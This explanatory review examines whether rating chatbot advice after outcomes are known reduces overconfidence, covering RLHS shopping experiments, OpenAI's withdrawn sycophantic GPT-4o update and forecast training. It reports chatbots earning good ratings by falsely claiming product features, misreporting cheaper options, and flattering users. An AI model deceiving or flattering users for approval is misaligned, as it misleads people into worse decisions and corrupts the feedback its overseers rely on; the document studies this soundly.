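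## Does delaying feedback until the outcome is known help?

Users can't check much of a chatbot's advice when they get it, but they often can later, such as after the television arrives or the election takes place. An immediate rating measures the user's expectations, which a chatbot can raise just by sounding sure. A later rating measures what the user got, and the chatbot's confidence doesn't change the television that arrives.

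### How a false claim earns a good rating

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared the two kinds of rating in simulated online shops. In one of their examples, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one that has it. The chatbot can see the following details, but the customer can't:

- $1,860, 8K resolution
- $1,438, 8K resolution
- $1,010, resolution not specified

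A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that the $1,010 set had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained on ratings given after the purchase recommended the $1,438 set.

The first chatbot was overconfident because it stated as fact something the listing didn't specify. Immediate ratings reward this. Suppose, for illustration, that a set with 8K is worth 1 to the customer, a set without it is worth −1, and half of the sets with unspecified resolution have it. A customer who hears "this one has 8K" might be 95% sure of it, and so expects 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 from buying the set. A customer who hears "the listing doesn't specify" expects 0. If customers rate the chatbot immediately, false certainty therefore gains it 0.90. After delivery, the average value of the purchase is 0 whatever the chatbot claimed, and the customer who heard the honest answer had the chance to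 buy a set that certainly has 8K instead.

### The theory behind hindsight simulation

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and it can be unethical to let people act on bad advice just to see what happens. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcomes, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS):

1. A user talks to the chatbot and decides what to do.
2. A language model, acting as a "world model", simulates what happens next.
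3. The user or another evaluator sees this outcome and then gives the rating.
4. The developer trains the chatbot on these ratings in the usual way, with PPO or DPO.

Their argument depends on whose beliefs determine the rating. With immediate feedback, raters average over the outcomes they expect, and the chatbot's answer influences those expectations. With hindsight feedback, the outcome comes from the world model. If the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's prompt, the chatbot can influence what the user buys but not how well the product works. Making the product sound better than it is then doesn't improve the chatbot's rating.

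Liang and colleagues also prove that ratings approach the user's full long-run benefit as the simulation covers more time. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, the part that a simulation of N steps leaves out can change a comparison by at most

γ^(N+1) × (largest reward − smallest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 for N = 0, about 1.1 for N = 20 and 0.05 for N = 50. A simulation that ends when a television is delivered would leave out a breakdown a year later. The proof assumes people are more likely to prefer outcomes that are better for them. It doesn't show that the simulated outcomes are accurate.

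### What happened to satisfaction and true utility

In the main experiments, a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers and the outcomes. It also compared the chatbots' answers in place of human raters, producing 11,000 comparisons for each kind of advice. Under "partial hindsight", the simulated customers learned only about the product they had bought.

The researchers measured true utility from the product details. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the $1,438 television scores 1 and the $1,860 one scores 0.77. These are the results for chatbots based on Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1:

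| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

When the chatbot was trained with PPO on immediate ratings, customers were almost perfectly satisfied, yet at least 71% must have bought a product without the feature they needed, because only that outcome scores below zero. When it was trained on hindsight ratings instead, the average purchase was worthwhile. Chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses showed the same pattern.

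The benefit also extended beyond shopping. The researchers used TrustLLM, a benchmark of trustworthiness, to test a shop chatbot based on Llama-3-8B. Hindsight training raised its average score for avoiding made-up information from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings lowered it from 0.44 to 0.43.

With partial hindsight, customers never learn about the products they didn't buy, so their ratings can't reflect false claims about those products. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot claimed that only a $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer got a suitable dishwasher and had no reason to complain. For the same reason, a chatbot that talked people out of good purchases might never get a bad rating for it.

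### Did real people benefit?

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots based on Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO on simulated ratings. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something then found out whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

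| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most for preference training. Real people gave the two chatbots almost equal ratings immediately after using them, although one served them far worse. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to choose the better one.

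This is good evidence that hindsight can help people in a simple shopping task. But the purchases were imaginary and participants received a fixed payment, so a bad choice didn't reduce their pay. The experiment also measured false claims, not calibration. The chatbots were given the product details, so most of their errors were misreports of those details. A chatbot that gives medical advice often has to estimate how likely it is to be right, and the study doesn't show whether hindsight ratings would train it to do that.

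There is some reason to expect delayed feedback to help, because raters are more likely to find out whether an answer is right if they wait for the outcome. By the earlier formula for when confidence is advantageous, a chatbot then gains less by sounding sure of doubtful answers.

### When the simulator is wrong

An imperfect simulator makes the reward noisier, but the reward can still favour good advice. Suppose the simulator gets 20% of outcomes wrong at random, regardless of what the chatbot claimed. Some bad purchases then look good and some good ones look bad, so the average difference in rating between them shrinks to 60% of its true size (1 − 2 × 0.2).

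Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by replacing Llama-3.1-70B with the much smaller model they were training. With PPO, true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

Consistent errors are more dangerous. If the simulator wrongly treats a herbal remedy as a cure for insomnia, every simulated patient who takes it will sleep well, and training will reward the chatbot for recommending it confidently. This is more likely when the simulator uses the same model as the chatbot, because the two will share errors. The shopping task hardly tests this problem, since the outcome depends on whether a product has a listed feature.

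The simulated people may also react differently from real people. In 10 scenarios with 30 participants each, the language model's preferred shop matched the majority's every time, and its purchasing decisions matched theirs 95% of the time. But if the true rate of agreement on shops were only 80%, there would still be about a 10% chance of a match in all 10 scenarios, and customers with one firm requirement are unusually easy to predict.

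### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT too eager to please its users. The update reached users on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

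The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Before the launch, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI released the update. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

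The fault in OpenAI's update was flattery rather than confidence, and an advisor can show either without the other. The case is still relevant because immediate approval contributed to the problem and also made the update look successful in testing. It is weaker evidence about causes than Liang and colleagues' experiments, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

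OpenAI's planned remedy also differs from waiting for outcomes. A user may stay satisfied for months with a chatbot that praises their business plan, and learn that the plan was bad only when the money runs out.

### Training on forecasts of real events

Forecasts are the clearest case of advice that can be checked once the outcome is known. A developer can ask a model how likely an event is, wait to see whether it happens, and reward the forecast with a scoring rule, much as RLCR does for factual answers.

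Most researchers avoid the wait by using events that have already happened. They choose events that took place after the model's training data ended, give it only news from before a cutoff date, and score its forecast against the known result. Three papers from overlapping teams at Lightning Rod Labs, a forecasting company, used this approach:

- Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and on computer-generated ones.
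- Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated from news, then tested it on questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus.
- Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, with five different scoring rules. The table shows the results for the logarithmic one.

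| Model | Test questions | Brier score before | Brier score after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 14B | 1,265 | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.089 | 0.062 |
| Qwen3-32B | 293 | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 965 | 0.186 | 0.165 | 0.110 | 0.043 |

Both measures improved in all three cases. The questions differed in difficulty, so scores from different rows aren't comparable. The trained DeepSeek model's figures combine seven forecasts per question, which may account for some of its gain. The model beat OpenAI's much larger o1, which had a Brier score of 0.202 and an ECE of 0.093, but not Polymarket's prices, which scored 0.151 and 0.043.

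Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used about 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions to train a model that searches for its own evidence. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.254, slightly better than the 0.256 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 but worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering "50%". The researchers left out questions on which the market was nearly certain and hid the market price from the models. When the price was visible, both the trained and untrained models came close to the market's score of 0.189.

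Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports that the best AI forecasters are approaching the accuracy of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. It adds that the most successful systems so far have combined an ordinary language model with a specialised method of gathering evidence, so their accuracy doesn't show that training on outcomes is necessary.

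For chatbots, it matters more whether calibration learned from forecasts carries over to other questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that training Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles also improved its calibration on three tests of factual knowledge and reasoning. This is encouraging because developers can generate such questions cheaply. As with RLCR, though, the reward applies to the stated probability and not to the wording of the answer.

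### How training can turn a fair reward into overconfidence

A scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities can still produce an overconfident model if the training algorithm distorts the rewards. GRPO, a common algorithm, has the model make several forecasts for each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each forecast's difference from the average score by the spread of the group's scores.

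Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the model tries two forecasts, with the negative Brier score as the reward:

| | Reward for "90%" | Reward for "100%" | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | −0.01 | 0 | "100%", by 0.01 |
| It doesn't happen | −0.81 | −1 | "90%", by 0.19 |

On average, "90%" scores better by 0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01. Dividing by the spread makes the two differences the same size. "100%" then scores much better on average, because it scores better nine times out of ten and its one large error no longer counts extra.

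In 2025 experiments by Turtel and colleagues, 39.3% of the model's forecasts with standard GRPO were either below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *AlphaBet* that the division also worsened forecasts on questions with several possible answers but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

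Repetition can cause a similar problem. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model's forecasts can drift towards 0% or 100% after it has been trained on the same questions enough times. A model that has received rewards for an event can learn the outcome instead of estimating its probability. Turtel and colleagues therefore trained the DeepSeek model on each question only once, in chronological order.

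### Waiting for outcomes

Using past events works only when someone has recorded the outcomes. News archives show who won an election, but not whether a particular user was right to leave their job. Questions about past events also become less useful as newer models learn the answers from their training data.

A developer would have to wait to learn how private advice turned out, and chatbots change quickly. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. By the time a user knows whether a year-long training plan worked, the model that suggested it may be several versions old. The result could still help train a reward model, but the newer chatbot may make different mistakes.

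Delaying feedback until the outcome is known is practical when the wait is short. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system in which models forecast events that haven't happened yet. The system stores each forecast, adds the reward once the outcome is known, and then updates the model. Open models improved over successive days of this training. Chandak and colleagues, however, considered waiting for events too slow and used past news instead.

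### Working out what caused the outcome

A good outcome doesn't prove that the advice was good. Suppose a chatbot's tips raise a job applicant's chance of an offer from 50% to 55%. A trial would need about 1,600 applicants with the tips and 1,600 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. One applicant's thumbs-up after getting the job is therefore almost no evidence of whether the tips helped.

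Judging an answer by its outcome can also penalise good reasoning or reward bad reasoning. Chandak and colleagues point out that even faulty reasoning has a high chance of earning a reward on yes-or-no questions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise what happened. Later ratings may also reflect earlier experiences, since people can keep doubting an AI's confident answers after it has become reliable.

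Assigning credit is also hard when advice builds up over time. Ye and colleagues had a model forecast each of 1,028 events on several dates, giving it about four chances to learn from each event. Its multi-answer Brier score, which adds up the errors for all the options and so is higher than the usual Brier score, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Training on one date per event reduced it only to 0.668. When the model carried notes from one date to the next, the score was slightly worse, at 0.630. The researchers suggest this was because training didn't reward the model for writing notes that improved its later forecasts.

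Several forecasts of the same event are still not independent tests of calibration. If a model says on four different dates that a candidate has a 90% chance of winning, and the candidate loses, all four forecasts score badly because of one outcome.

### How many outcomes does it take?

Suppose an advisor claims to be 90% sure every time, and you suspect that they are right only 70% of the time. Each right answer is 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29 times as likely from a 90% advisor as from a 70% one. Each wrong answer is three times as likely from the 70% advisor. If you want evidence of 20 to 1, you need the following number of outcomes on average:

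- about 26 if the advisor really is right 90% of the time: ln 20 / [0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.3)]
- about 20 if the advisor is right 70% of the time: ln 20 / [0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.1)]

Smaller differences take much longer to detect. Telling an advisor who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 90% of the time takes roughly 67 to 82 outcomes. Few people ask a chatbot that many checkable questions about one subject, such as their taxes, so most users could not notice moderate overconfidence on that subject even if they remembered every result.

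Developers can pool outcomes from many users to collect enough of them to check a chatbot's calibration. They would still need separate records for different subjects, because a chatbot can be calibrated about football and overconfident about medicine.

### Users who never report back

Pooling reports doesn't help if the missing ones differ from the ones that arrive. Users check confident advisors less, so voluntary feedback will tend to under-report those advisors' errors. Suppose a confident chatbot and a hesitant one each give 1,000 answers and get 200 wrong. If users discovered errors at the rates at which Sah and colleagues' participants bought feedback (13% with a confident advisor and 32% with a hesitant one) and reported every error they found, the developer would hear of about 26 errors from the confident chatbot and 64 from the hesitant one. The confident chatbot would look more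 than twice as reliable, and collecting more answers in the same way would make the developer more certain of this mistake.

Some users also can't report an error because they never learn of it. Someone who follows confident advice to avoid a safe medicine won't find out that it would have helped, just as the dishwasher customer never learned about the cheaper model.

Developers could instead choose conversations at random and find out what happened, whether or not the user complained. If they checked 400 answers given with 90% confidence, they could measure the accuracy of such answers to within about three percentage points. Users would have to agree to the follow-up, and the result would be reliable only if those for whom the advice failed were as likely to reply as those for whom it worked.
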